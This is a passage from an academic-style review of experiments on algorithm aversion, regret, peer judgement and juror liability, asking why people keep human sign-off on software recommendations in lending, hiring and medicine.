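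Neither study examines human sign-off, because nobody had to approve a recommendation before it took effect. Niszczota and Antoniou's participants judged a model that made or answered an offer by itself, and in Mutzner and colleagues' game the program was a fellow player. The participants were members of the public or an online pool rather than recruiters answering about their colleagues. A project at the Mannheim research centre MZES, *Norms and Normative Expectations in Algorithmic Decision-Support Systems*, comes closer. Its researchers plan surveys and experiments on what employees and employers expect when algorithms help to select staff or set wages, but the project description includes no results yet.

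## Experiments that changed which decision-maker was said to be usual

Three teams have experimentally changed people's beliefs about whether a person or an algorithm usually does a particular job, which are close to the beliefs that matter for sign-off. They then described a mistake and measured how people reacted. All three found that people judge a mistake more harshly when the unusual decision-maker made it. The teams disagree about how much this matters compared with a plain dislike of algorithms, and none of them studied people who sign off on automated decisions.

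### A wrong blood test

Bogard (2022), in *Three Essays on Norms*, reports five experiments that he ran with Suzanne Shu. The experiments build on Kahneman and Miller's Norm Theory (1986), which holds that a bad outcome hurts more after an unusual action because it is easy to imagine having done the usual thing instead. Suppose two drivers each pick up a hitchhiker who robs them. Most people expect the driver who normally never stops for hitchhikers to feel more regret than the one who always does.

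In Norm Theory, "norm" means whatever is normal. The driver regrets departing from his own routine, and his regret doesn't depend on what other drivers do or think. Evidence for Norm Theory is therefore not necessarily evidence for Bicchieri's theory.

Bogard and Shu suspected that earlier research on algorithm aversion had mixed up two causes. It had mostly used tasks that people usually do, such as reading medical scans or selecting university applicants, so participants might have objected to the algorithm because it was an algorithm or because using one was unusual. They therefore varied both whether an algorithm made the decision and whether using one was usual.

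In the first experiment, 1,168 Americans read about Smith, who had felt ill for weeks and whose doctor sent a blood sample to a laboratory to check for a rare condition. Some participants read that a doctor nearly always analyses the blood, and others read that a computer algorithm does. Smith then chose either the usual analyst or the other one. The analysis wrongly found no sign of the condition, and Smith fell ill again a few weeks later. Participants rated how much Smith would regret the choice of analyst, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (a lot).

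Departing from the usual procedure raised expected regret by 1.14 points, and choosing the algorithm raised it by 0.58. Together, these effects explain why the choice that participants expected Smith to regret more depended on which was usual. When doctors were usual, both effects applied to choosing the algorithm, so participants expected 1.14 + 0.58 = 1.72 points more regret than if Smith had chosen a doctor. When algorithms were usual, choosing the algorithm still added 0.58 points, but choosing a doctor added 1.14. This predicts 0.56 points more regret for choosing a doctor, close to the estimate of 0.55.

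Unfortunately, the story also described the usual analyst's results as 99 percent accurate and didn't mention the other analyst's accuracy. Departing from the usual procedure therefore meant passing over a test that is right 99 times in 100 for one that might be much worse, and anyone in Smith's position would regret that even if there were no norm.

### When participants chose for themselves

The second experiment used the same story with 548 people and added a question about which analyst they would choose for their own health screening. The table shows how many would abandon the kind of analyst they had just seen make a mistake, excluding those who were indifferent.

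| | Doctors usual | Algorithms usual |
|---|---|---|
| Would switch to an algorithm after a doctor's mistake | 28% | 76% |
| Would switch to a doctor after an algorithm's mistake | 96% | 56% |

When participants were told that doctors usually made the decision, nearly all of them switched away from an algorithm that erred, while most stayed with a doctor who erred. When they were told that algorithms usually made it, more switched away from the doctor than from the algorithm. On average, being the unusual decision-maker raised the rate of switching by 44 percentage points, and being an algorithm raised it by 24.

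The same participants' regret ratings were less clear-cut. Breaking with the usual procedure raised expected regret by 0.73 points and using the algorithm raised it by 0.80, so the two effects were about equal. When algorithms were usual, participants expected effectively the same regret from choosing the algorithm as from choosing the doctor (0.08 points more for the algorithm). Bogard describes this as a replication of the first experiment. The usual procedure did make a large difference again, but the reversal in regret did not recur.

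Regret also explained little of what people chose. In a statistical model of the switching decision, breaking with the usual procedure had a total effect of 1.88, of which 0.31, or about a sixth, came through expected regret. A single question may measure regret badly, or participants may have had another reason for preferring the usual analyst, and the 99 percent figure is an obvious candidate.

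### Bets, routes and baseball players

In the third experiment, which had lower stakes, 469 participants read about Smith, who paid $10 to enter a football pool with a $1,000 prize for the best predictions over a season, but didn't win. Some were told that entrants almost always make their own predictions, and others that entrants almost always use an algorithm. Departing from the usual method raised expected regret by 0.76 points. After accounting for this, Bogard and Shu estimated that using the algorithm added 0.19 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

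Participants in the earlier experiments were told what was usual, which rarely happens in life. In the fourth experiment, 390 people gave their own impression instead. They read about two travellers who were late for a flight. One took a detour suggested by the cab driver, the other took one suggested by Google Maps, and both missed the plane. Participants then rated whose advice they would follow next time and how normal it is to navigate by each, on scales from −3 (human) to +3 (Google Maps). Each additional point towards Google Maps on the normality scale was associated with a 0.46-point stronger preference for it. After reading about both failures, 72.2 percent preferred Google Maps, about the same as the 71.4 percent in a separate group that hadn't read about any failure.

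Nobody randomized anything here, so the causation could run the other way. People who like Google Maps may assume that everyone uses it, which is the false consensus effect again. They may also think it both common and good because it usually works for them.

The fifth experiment was the first to involve real money. Its 911 participants played the part of a baseball recruiter, and each saw ten forecasts of players' careers and how the players had turned out. The forecasts were identical for everyone, but some participants believed a talent scout had made them and others believed an algorithm had. They then read a short text saying either that professional teams mostly rely on scouts or that they mostly rely on statistical models. Finally, they chose whether the scout's or the algorithm's future forecasts would determine their bonus, which was 10 cents for each forecast close enough to the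 truth.

Participants' odds of switching to the other forecaster were about 6.6 times as high when the one they had watched was the unusual one as when it was the usual one. Those who had watched the algorithm were, if anything, less likely to switch than those who had watched the scout, with odds about half as high. This experiment is the best evidence in the series that a belief about what is usual changes what people do. But the bonus gave participants more reason to care about accuracy. They had seen only one forecaster's record, and knew only whether professional teams relied on the other. Teams have good reason to use whatever works, so a participant who cared only about her bonus, and not about fitting in, could sensibly have followed them.

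### Admissions officers and loudspeakers

*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies in which 1,199 Americans were asked to decide whether an organisation that discovers a mistake should keep the person or program that made it.

In the first experiment, 594 people read that a state commission was reviewing how a college screened its applicants. For some participants, the college's conventional screener was a human admissions officer, and for others it was an algorithm. The commission tested either the conventional screener or the alternative. It gave the screener 100 old applications and asked it to pick out the 30 from students who had gone on to fail. The screener missed 16. Participants never learned how the other screener would have done.

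The second study had 605 participants and moved the story to a loudspeaker factory. A human analyst or an algorithm had to find 30 defective speakers among 100, and missed 12.

At the end, participants recommended either humans or algorithms for future use. The table shows the share who still recommended the kind of decision-maker that had just failed the test.

| Task and who made the mistakes | Humans conventional | Algorithms conventional |
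|---|---|---|
| Admissions, human | 55.5% | 18.0% |
| Admissions, algorithm | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| Loudspeakers, human | 48.3% | 7.2% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm | 6.0% | 30.7% |

When told that humans were the convention, participants were far more forgiving of the human in both tasks. When told that algorithms were the convention, they treated the two alike in admissions and favoured the algorithm in the loudspeaker factory. Tariq and colleagues call this bias against whichever option is not the established one "alternate aversion", and they conclude that calling the algorithm conventional completely offset the aversion to it.

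The figures support a weaker conclusion for admissions, where being conventional protected a human screener much better than an algorithm. After the conventional screener had failed, more than half of participants stood by the human, but fewer than one in five stood by the algorithm, and the rest preferred an untested human officer. The gap was smaller for loudspeakers, where 48.3 percent stood by the human and 30.7 percent by the algorithm. Tariq and colleagues suggest it may matter that a bad admissions decision harms an applicant while a bad inspection harms a loudspeaker, though the two stories also differ in other ways.

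A few sentences of background about which decision-maker was conventional led to large changes in how many people recommended humans. When the results are combined regardless of who made the mistakes, 72 percent of people recommended humans in admissions if humans were described as conventional, and 49 percent did if algorithms were. For loudspeakers, the share fell from 71 percent to 38 percent.

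Participants' opinions of the mistakes themselves moved less. On a 1-to-6 scale combining how serious a mistake was with how much it worried participants, the algorithm's mistakes in admissions scored 0.78 points worse than the human's when humans were conventional, and 0.31 points worse when algorithms were. For loudspeakers, the gaps were 0.69 and 0.23. Participants apparently still thought the algorithm's mistakes were worse, even when they no longer penalized the algorithm for them in choosing what to use next.

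A further question, about whether the organisation should keep its conventional method, is harder to interpret than the recommendations because of how it was scored. To get a score for whoever had made the mistakes, the researchers reversed the answers when the alternative had failed. A participant who always answers 5 out of 6 when asked whether to keep an existing method would therefore give a failed conventional screener 5 and a failed alternative 2, whatever she thought of their mistakes.

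### A new employee's bad report

The third team predicted the same ranking as in the first blood-test experiment but found the opposite. In *Would I regret being different?*, 245 people in the UK imagined that they had just joined a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis for a client. They could ask a senior analyst for help or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT. Unsure which to choose, they noticed that either their manager or their colleagues usually chose one of these options. They then read which option they had chosen and that the client was disappointed with the analysis.

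Participants answered five questions about their regret, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5. Going against what was usual raised regret by 0.25 points, while using AI raised it by 0.89. Whether the participant had watched colleagues or a manager made no clear difference. The researchers think their story may not have conveyed the manager's higher status strongly enough.

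The average scores show where the 0.25 comes from.

| | Analysts usual | AI usual |
|---|---|---|
| Employee asked an analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| Employee used AI | 4.32 | 3.91 |

Using AI was about 0.4 points less regrettable when everyone else used it, but asking an analyst was hardly more regrettable in an office where everyone used AI. An unusual choice counted against the employee only when that choice was to use AI. The pattern was weaker in the blood test scenario in Bogard and Shu's second experiment, where breaking with the usual procedure added about 0.9 points of regret when Smith chose the algorithm and 0.55 when Smith chose the doctor.

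If this asymmetry holds for human sign-off, dropping the practice would be harder than bringing it back. Suppose one bank reviews every refusal by hand and another lets the software decide. An officer who skipped a file at the first bank would feel she had taken a risk. An officer who insisted on reading a file at the second might seem slow, but nobody would expect her to regret it much.

### Why the rankings differ

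The experiments used different regret scales, so the table also gives each effect as a share of its scale's range.

| Story | Effect of breaking with what is usual | Effect of using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test, first experiment | 1.14 (19%) | 0.58 (10%) |
| Blood test, second experiment | 0.73 (12%) | 0.80 (13%) |
| Football pool | 0.76 (13%) | 0.19 (3%), not clearly above zero |
| Consulting report | 0.25 (6%) | 0.89 (22%) |

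The length of the scale can't explain the disagreement, because a longer scale enlarges both effects equally without changing their order. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. Allowing for sampling error, the effect of breaking with what is usual was between 1 and 11 percent of the scale in the consulting story and between 16 and 22 percent in the first blood test. The second blood test used the same story as the first, but its effect fell between those two, so small changes seem able to alter the ranking, whatever determines it.

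One likely reason is that the blood-test story described a much stronger norm, in which one analyst "nearly always" did the work and had a 99 percent success rate. The new consultant saw only what some people in the office usually did, and did not know whether it worked. If participants in the consulting story had learned that nearly every analyst in the industry used AI, and that clients were happy with 99 percent of the reports, the 0.25 would probably have been larger.

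The difference between the tasks could explain why using the algorithm mattered so much more in the consulting story. A blood analysis has a right answer, and many people would expect a machine to be good at finding it. A market report depends on what the particular client wants, which a senior analyst might know and a chatbot probably wouldn't. Using the chatbot could also look like a shortcut. Participants who had "used" AI often explained that it was quicker or that they hadn't wanted to bother anyone, which would be embarrassing to tell a disappointed client.

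Blame may matter as well. A new employee who follows a senior analyst's bad advice can blame the analyst, as some participants did. Blaming ChatGPT is less convincing. This would fit the football pool, where Smith was the human forecaster and had nobody else to blame for his predictions. There, the extra regret from using an algorithm almost disappeared. The comparison is only suggestive, since football differs from medicine and consulting in many ways.

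*Would I regret being different?* also suggests that people expect more regret in medicine and betting because more is at stake. That could explain stronger feelings overall but not the ranking, because higher stakes should also make it worse to have trusted an algorithm, and a $10 bet hardly has higher stakes than disappointing a client in one's first week.

The two stories also differ in whose regret participants rated. Participants guessed at Smith's feelings but imagined themselves as the consultant. People may be readier to blame a stranger than themselves for ignoring the usual procedure. Nobody has tested both stories together using the same scale and point of view, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. It would be a mistake to treat either ranking as the general rule when diagnosing sign-off.

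### What participants may have read into "usual"

All three teams tried to change something like what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, and none set out to change a normative one. Bogard says he uses "norm" to mean the most common choice, and the consulting study deliberately left out approval to isolate the effect of conduct.

Participants may have inferred what other people thought of AI from what those people usually did. In the consulting study, people explained in their own words what had influenced the decision, and the researchers classed 43 answers as concerning appearances. One person worried about being "negatively judged" if colleagues found out about the AI. This participant inferred the colleagues' attitude from their behavior, since the story hadn't said what they thought of AI. The finding that usual practice matters could therefore reflect a descriptive norm, a social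 norm or a mixture of the two, and these experiments can't distinguish them.

Participants may also have inferred that the usual option works better. Another of the consulting participants took the colleagues' use of AI as a sign that it was a "tried, tested and trusted method". This inference is often sensible, since a laboratory that has used the same analyst for years has presumably noticed how often the analyst is wrong. But people who follow the majority for this reason would stop as soon as they had better information about accuracy, as would the loan officer who takes her colleagues' neglect of the files as a sign that the software has improved.

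Tariq and colleagues varied even more at once. They described the conventional option as in use for ten years, chosen by 85 percent of the industry, and essential to the system's continued functioning. Only the 85 percent figure is about what others do. Ten years of use suggests reliability. Replacing a screener that the system depends on would be expensive, so a participant might keep it to avoid the expense even if she thought every other college had made a bad choice. Because the three descriptions always appeared together, the results can't show whether prevalence alone would have had any effect.

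They acknowledge that participants may have assumed the conventional option performed best, or taken its description as a hint about the right answer. They reply that real-world conventions carry the same hints. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict how people will react once algorithms are common. It doesn't help much to explain why a signer keeps reading, because for that we need to know which hint she is responding to. To separate the hints, an experiment would have to hold accuracy fixed and vary empirical and normative expectations independently.

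### The distance between these choices and a signature

All of these experiments compared a person with an algorithm, whereas in human sign-off the software recommends and a person approves. Participants who learn that algorithms nearly always analyse the blood don't learn whether a doctor then signs the result. A strong norm of using software can exist alongside an equally strong norm of checking it, so the finding that people accept algorithms once they are usual doesn't imply that they would accept decisions nobody had approved.

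The people in these experiments were also not in a signer's position. Smith was a patient, and the participants in the admissions study were onlookers advising a commission. The new consultant comes closest, as an employee with a boss and a client, but she was looking for help and had no recommendation to approve. Participants in the baseball experiment made a choice with money at stake, but choosing the scout took no more effort than choosing the algorithm. A caseworker who reads a file gives up twenty minutes. Regret ratings don't show whether a belief about colleagues is strong enough to make the caseworker spend that time, which is the important question for sign-off.

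The effect of regret is also more limited in some fields than in others. Bogard cites research showing that people try hardest to avoid regret when they expect to learn the outcome. Smith found out within weeks, and a physician who renews the wrong drug may find out too. A recruiter who rejects a good applicant without reading the application will almost certainly never hear about it, so she has little regret to anticipate. If people follow the usual procedure because they fear regret, physicians should keep reading more reliably than recruiters do.

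The same attachment to the usual that keeps human sign-off in place could also keep signers from disagreeing with the software. Where colleagues usually confirm the recommendation, as the Polish clerks did, Norm Theory would predict that a loan officer expects more regret from overruling a refusal, if the borrower then defaults, than from confirming a wrong one. She would have this reason to confirm even if nobody could blame her for the default. Signers might then confirm recommendations without reviewing them, though none of the three teams tested this.

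## How others judge people who rely on an algorithm

A loan officer can privately regret an unusual decision, but other people's judgement can influence her only if she anticipates it. Her colleagues may think less of officers who let the software decide, but she may not know this. She may also fear disapproval that nobody feels, or know what her colleagues think and still approve the software's refusals without reading them. Many studies of reactions to people who use AI measure only what observers think, which tells us little about what the officer expects or does.

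### A sorting job with and without an audience

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people rely less on AI when somebody can see them doing it. He hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them $10 each to sort 50 blurred pictures into categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Workers knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time. They first chose a category and then saw the AI's recommendation. If the two differed, they could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's.

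An HR specialist would then score the workers, and the scores would help decide which 30 percent got a second job at double the pay. Almog told a third of the workers that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct, and told the rest that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist had to judge who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI to help, so in principle nobody had a reason to hide their switching.

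| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, out of all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, out of pictures where worker and AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers who knew that their reliance would be visible switched to the AI's answer less often and made more mistakes. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate. They were also no better at spotting the AI's errors. To check this, Almog randomly cancelled 14 percent of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. Their average gain from the AI's help fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the gain of workers whose reliance was visible (20.3), so the visible group's extra disagreement with the AI helped no more than disagreeing at random.

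If a bank tries to improve review by publishing how often each officer overrules the software, officers might overrule it more often to look independent, without reading any more files. This might reduce accuracy less in lending than in Almog's study, where no worker was as accurate alone as the AI. A loan officer may have information about an applicant that the software lacks.

### What the workers feared, and how they judged each other

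After the task, Almog let the workers choose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profiles would describe them as hard-working, highly skilled, or confident in their own judgement. Some workers were told that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Of these workers, 25.8 percent chose the sentence about confidence, compared with 11.9 percent of those whose reliance was hidden. Almog concludes that workers fear heavy reliance will look like a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

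Effort was still the most popular choice in the visible groups, at 48.7 percent. Almog also reminded these workers that heavy reliance might worry future employers and that their sentence could help with this, so he partly suggested the fear he was measuring. The reminder can't explain why they switched less during the task, because it came afterwards.

The workers had some reason to expect a penalty for relying on the AI. Almog rehired some of them and asked 93 who had been in the visible groups to score 20 other workers' profiles, which showed accuracy and reliance on the AI. Evaluators earned more if they were paired with an accurate partner, and they were more likely to be paired with workers they scored highly. Each percentage point of accuracy added about 1 point to a profile's score, and each percentage point of reliance subtracted 0.36. Three extra switches therefore lowered a worker's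 score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores clearly responded to reliance, 69 gave lower scores to workers who relied on the AI more.

Almog's model shows what such a penalty does to a worker who wants a high score. Let *p* be the probability that her own answer is right and *κ* the probability that the AI's is. If nobody can see her reliance, she should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. If she expects a penalty, she should switch only when

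*p < κ − λ*

where *λ* is the amount of accuracy that would make up for one more unit of reliance. The evaluators' scores imply a *λ* of about 0.36. Suppose the AI has an 85 percent chance of being right about a picture. A worker who expected that penalty would keep her own answer whenever she gave it at least a 49 percent chance, and so would knowingly submit many answers that were probably worse than the AI's.

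Almog told half of the workers in the visible groups that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, expecting this to make them worry less. These workers cut their switching by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for those who weren't told, a difference that could easily be chance. Workers often explained that the specialist would now expect more of them, so they had tried to meet that expectation by using the AI less.

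The specialist was a stranger with influence over the workers' next contract, so self-interest could explain much of the effect. But Almog reports that in a companion experiment, people used AI less in front of others even when no money depended on it. A loan officer might respond to both financial and social pressure, since her supervisor controls her promotion and she works alongside her colleagues.

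### Hiring managers with nobody watching

People also avoid handing decisions to algorithms when no one is watching. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) ran an online experiment with 744 Americans as workers and 754 as managers. The workers solved pattern puzzles, counted zeros in a grid, and then did a "job" that mixed the two tasks. Whoever chose which of two workers to hire knew only their gender and their scores on the first two tasks. A manager earned £2 if the worker hired in a randomly chosen pair was the better of the two at the job.

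In a study by Dargnies and colleagues, an algorithm picked the better worker 67 percent of the time and managers 56 percent, yet only 34 percent of managers let the algorithm choose for them. When the researchers told another group of managers how many good choices they themselves had made, 50 percent handed over the decision. The increase came from managers who stood to gain from using the algorithm, many of whom had overestimated their skill. Explaining how the algorithm worked made no clear difference.

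These managers had no colleagues or superiors to impress. If managers at a real company insisted on approving every hire, a researcher might attribute this to a norm even if each manager simply thought he was a good judge of people. Telling them their own success rates would help separate the two explanations, because a manager who fears his colleagues' disapproval should keep insisting on approving hires even after he learns that he judges candidates poorly.

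Workers were more evenly divided. In the basic version, 53 percent wanted a manager to decide and 47 percent wanted the algorithm, but with about 250 people that gap could be due to chance. The algorithm deducted 0.35 points from a man's predicted score because women did better at the job than men with the same earlier scores. When the algorithm ignored gender, 59 percent of workers chose it. Workers also tended to choose whichever decision-maker they thought would favour their own sex. A recruiter who reviews applications because she assumes applicants want a human decision would have been wrong about roughly half of these workers.

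### Blame for dismissals

People who want to avoid blame could be more willing to let software decide, especially when the decision is unpleasant. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the machine?*, asked 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany to imagine making personnel decisions. One group decided whom to promote and the other whom to dismiss. Half of each group could test an algorithm before choosing whether to leave the decision to it.

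Participants were somewhat more inclined to hand dismissals over to the algorithm than promotions, but this depended heavily on whether they had tested it and on how much they trusted human and machine forecasts. Overall, their aversion to the algorithm outweighed any wish to avoid blame.

Maasland and Weißmüller varied how unpleasant the decision was but not its audience. Their experiment therefore can't show whether someone hands over a dismissal because she dreads her colleagues' anger or because she would feel guilty even if nobody found out. The participants could also hand off the decision, whereas a manager who signs a dismissal that software recommended still has her name on the letter. Maasland and Weißmüller cite earlier experiments in which people blamed whoever carried out a decision rather than whoever was responsible for it, so the manager may be blamed for a choice she didn't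 make.

### Managers' views of AI that acts alone

The four experiments in *Do managers accept artificial intelligence?* (Gieselmann, Erdsiek and colleagues, 2025) included software that both decides and acts, which is the arrangement that sign-off is meant to prevent. Neither hiring experiment covered this. The four experiments had 2,025 participants, whom Lau, in *Human Resources, Non-Human Decisions*, describes as people with management experience in Germany and the UK. They read vignettes about AI tools that ranged from only monitoring information to carrying out decisions by themselves, then rated how risky each tool was and how willing they would be to invest in it or use it.

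Managers accepted AI less in human resources than in finance or marketing. They also accepted it less when it put decisions into effect without prior human control. Lau reports that this was true in every business area, and that chief executives and department heads reacted like other managers.

This suggests that many managers would keep a sign-off requirement if the choice were theirs, but it doesn't explain why. A manager might consider autonomous software risky because it makes errors, because customers could sue, or because staff would be angry. Only the last reason involves other people's opinions. The managers also didn't rate an employee who let the software decide. A manager could consider an autonomous tool too risky to buy and still not think less of a recruiter who routinely clicks "confirm".

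### What doctors think of colleagues who use AI

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) surveyed 276 clinicians at two Johns Hopkins hospitals in Baltimore in 2024 for *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*. Each read about a physician who assessed a patient with diabetes and recommended a new drug. The physician used no AI in one version, used generative AI as her main decision-making tool in another, and used it only to verify her own decision in a third.

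On a scale from 1 to 7, the clinicians rated the clinical skill of the physician without AI at 5.93 on average, compared with 4.99 for the one who used AI for verification and 3.79 for the one who relied mainly on it. Using AI for verification therefore lowered the rating by a little less than half as much as relying mainly on it. Ratings of general competence followed the same pattern. Although the clinicians rated physicians who used AI lower, they saw some value in the technology, rating its usefulness for accurate assessments at 4.30 out of 7, and at 4.96 if their institution had customised it.

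Yang and colleagues invited about 4,000 people, so the 7 percent who finished the survey may have had unusually firm opinions. A bigger problem in applying the study to sign-off is that no version of the story described a physician who received an AI's recommendation, checked the patient's record and then approved it. We can't tell whether the clinicians objected to the absence of an independent decision or to the AI itself. The physician rated 4.99 had made her own decision first and still lost almost a point, which suggests that they objected partly to the AI.

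The survey also didn't ask the clinicians how they thought their colleagues would answer. A physician at the same hospital might wrongly believe that all her colleagues were comfortable with AI, in which case the low ratings wouldn't affect her prescribing until she learned of them.

Other surveys of physicians address this question even less directly. In *Triadic relations in healthcare*, 71.8 percent of physicians agreed that generative AI should mainly assist physicians rather than deal directly with patients. This result shows what most of them think AI should do, but it doesn't show whether any of them would criticize a colleague who let it renew a prescription, or whether they know that so many others agree.

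### What jurors think of radiologists who disagree with AI

Physicians who follow an AI may lose their colleagues' respect, but they may also lose a lawsuit if they depart from it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people, acting as jurors, judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They blamed the radiologist more if an AI had found it.

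In a study summarized by AZmed, a vendor of radiology software, 72.9 percent of participants held a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had spotted, compared with 50.0 percent when the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the shares were 78.7 and 63.5 percent. Participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if they knew how often the AI raised false alarms. When they learned that half of its alarms were false, the share for the brain bleed that the AI had spotted fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent.

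American jurors seem to react similarly to treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 adults stories in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient then came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. They investigated whether the same is true where court-appointed experts decide liability instead of jurors.

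Jurors also care about how the radiologist reached the wrong answer. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors. A radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it both before and after. Nearly 75 percent of jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in his duty of care, compared with 53 percent for the one who read it twice.

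Both radiologists wrongly overruled the AI, so the jurors were responding to the review itself. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Colleagues and jurors were judging at different moments. The Baltimore clinicians rated a physician whose patient had come to no harm, while the jurors already knew that the AI had been right. A physician who worries about both groups might satisfy them by making up her mind before she looks at the AI's output, since she then loses less of her colleagues' respect and has a better defence in court. But in sign-off, the recommendation is usually already on the screen when she opens the case. If she disagrees with it, fear of jurors gives her a reason to go along with it anyway. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the 2026 experiment, makes this point about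 radiologists and adds that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result.

### Lending and government

Evidence about lending and government is less direct. Gieselmann and colleagues found that managers minded AI less in finance than in human resources. A loan refusal resembles decisions in both areas, because it is a financial calculation that also affects an individual as a rejected job application does. Managers at a lender might therefore accept software that manages its cash more readily than software that turns down loan applicants.

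Some evidence from government concerns judges, who can be thought of as signing off in front of a very large audience. Almog cites a 2024 study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, which found that judges changed how they used algorithmic recommendations when public scrutiny increased. Because scrutiny was closely tied to the timing of re-election, the judges may have cared about what people thought of them or only about keeping their jobs. Almog designed his own experiment partly because such data can't separate the two motives.

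People sometimes prefer to have an algorithm decide. In an experiment by Chugunova and others (2022), mentioned by Dargnies and colleagues, over 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for redistributing money between people, a task close to awarding benefits. They still viewed human decisions more favourably. A caseworker who assumes that claimants would resent an automated award could be mistaken.

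### Handing a moral decision to AI

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general dislike of letting machines decide. Its two studies, with 5,639 participants in total, concerned a choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate the choice, some to another participant and others to an AI about which they learned almost nothing.

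In the first study, which used mostly students, 17 percent delegated to the AI when they could, and 7 percent delegated to another person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, 28 percent delegated to the AI and 18 percent to another person. Most people with access to the AI still made the decision themselves (83 percent in the first study and 72 percent in the second).

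Hüholt and Szech think that AI appeals to people who want to avoid responsibility. Their evidence comes from comparing real donations with hypothetical ones. When the money was real, delegation to AI rose from 26 to 30 percent, while delegation to another person fell from 21 to 16 percent. People who could delegate to AI also rated its abilities higher when the money was real (2.81 versus 2.63 on a five-point scale), as if they were persuading themselves to trust it.

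These differences are small, and the students' own explanations suggest a simpler motive. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44 percent said it would make a better decision, and only 19 percent wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4 percent expected a better decision and 44 percent wanted to hand over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech suspect, however, that people may hide an unflattering motive even from themselves.

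AI may have done better in the donation task than in the hiring task because the donation task had no right answer, so participants had no skill to be overconfident about, and because the alternative delegate was a random stranger. The comparison leaves out the arrangement most relevant to sign-off, in which the AI recommends a charity and the participant approves it.

The participants also had no observers to judge them for delegating. Research reviewed by Hüholt and Szech suggests that observers' reactions depend on the outcome. Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. But Feier and colleagues (2021) found that after a bad outcome, observers gave lighter punishments to people who had delegated to a machine. A caseworker might therefore be glad to let software settle a hard case and think less of a colleague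 who did the same, but forgive that colleague more readily if the decision turned out badly.

### Which of these findings concern normative expectations

To show that normative expectations sustain sign-off, a study would have to measure or change those expectations and then observe what signers did. The table shows which of these steps each of the main studies took.

| Study | Whose opinion or choice it records | Beliefs about others' opinions | Effect of those beliefs on conduct |
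|---|---|---|---|
| Almog | Workers scoring other workers | Inferred from workers' choices and comments | Tested indirectly, by making reliance visible |
| Yang and colleagues | Clinicians rating a colleague | Not measured | Not tested |
| Mock-juror experiment described by Penn State | Members of the public judging a radiologist | Not measured | Not tested |
| Gieselmann and colleagues | Managers rating a tool | Not measured | Not tested |
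| Dargnies and colleagues | Managers and workers choosing for themselves | Not measured for approval | Not tested |
| Maasland and Weißmüller | Students and young professionals choosing for themselves | Fear of blame assumed from the type of decision | Not tested |
| Hüholt and Szech | Members of the public choosing for themselves | Not measured | Not tested |

Only Almog's experiment connects an expectation to behavior. The workers acted differently when the specialist could see how much they relied on the AI, so they must have expected some reaction. But they probably didn't expect the kind that Bicchieri's theory requires. They seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves, and an employer can prefer confident workers without thinking that the others have neglected a duty. The evaluators may also have been judging ability rather than duty. If two workers both scored 80 percent and one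 had hardly used the AI, it is natural to guess that she was more talented.

The clinicians' ratings have the same limitation, because they concerned skill and competence. The mock jurors, by contrast, answered a question about obligation when they judged whether the radiologist had met his duty of care, and their answers depended on how he had reviewed the scan. Those answers are close to a personal normative belief in favour of substantive review. But jurors are strangers whom a radiologist meets only if something goes badly wrong. If he reads scans twice because of them, fear of liability explains it better than a social norm does.

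How an officer responds also depends on what she thinks her colleagues disapprove of. If she believes they look down on people who need the software, she can protect her reputation without reading any files. She can overrule a few recommendations at random, as Almog's workers in effect did, or keep quiet about how much she relies on the software. Almog cites a 2025 study by Ling, Kale and Imas that found people under-reported their use of AI even in a university survey, where little was at stake. She would have a reason to open the file only if she believed her colleagues think she owes the applicant a proper look, and none of these studies measured that belief.

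## Designing a vignette experiment on sign-off

An experiment that changes officers' beliefs about their colleagues is hard to run in a real office, because no bank will tell half of its staff to stop reading files. A researcher can instead describe an invented lender to loan officers and randomly vary what its staff do and what they think officers should do.

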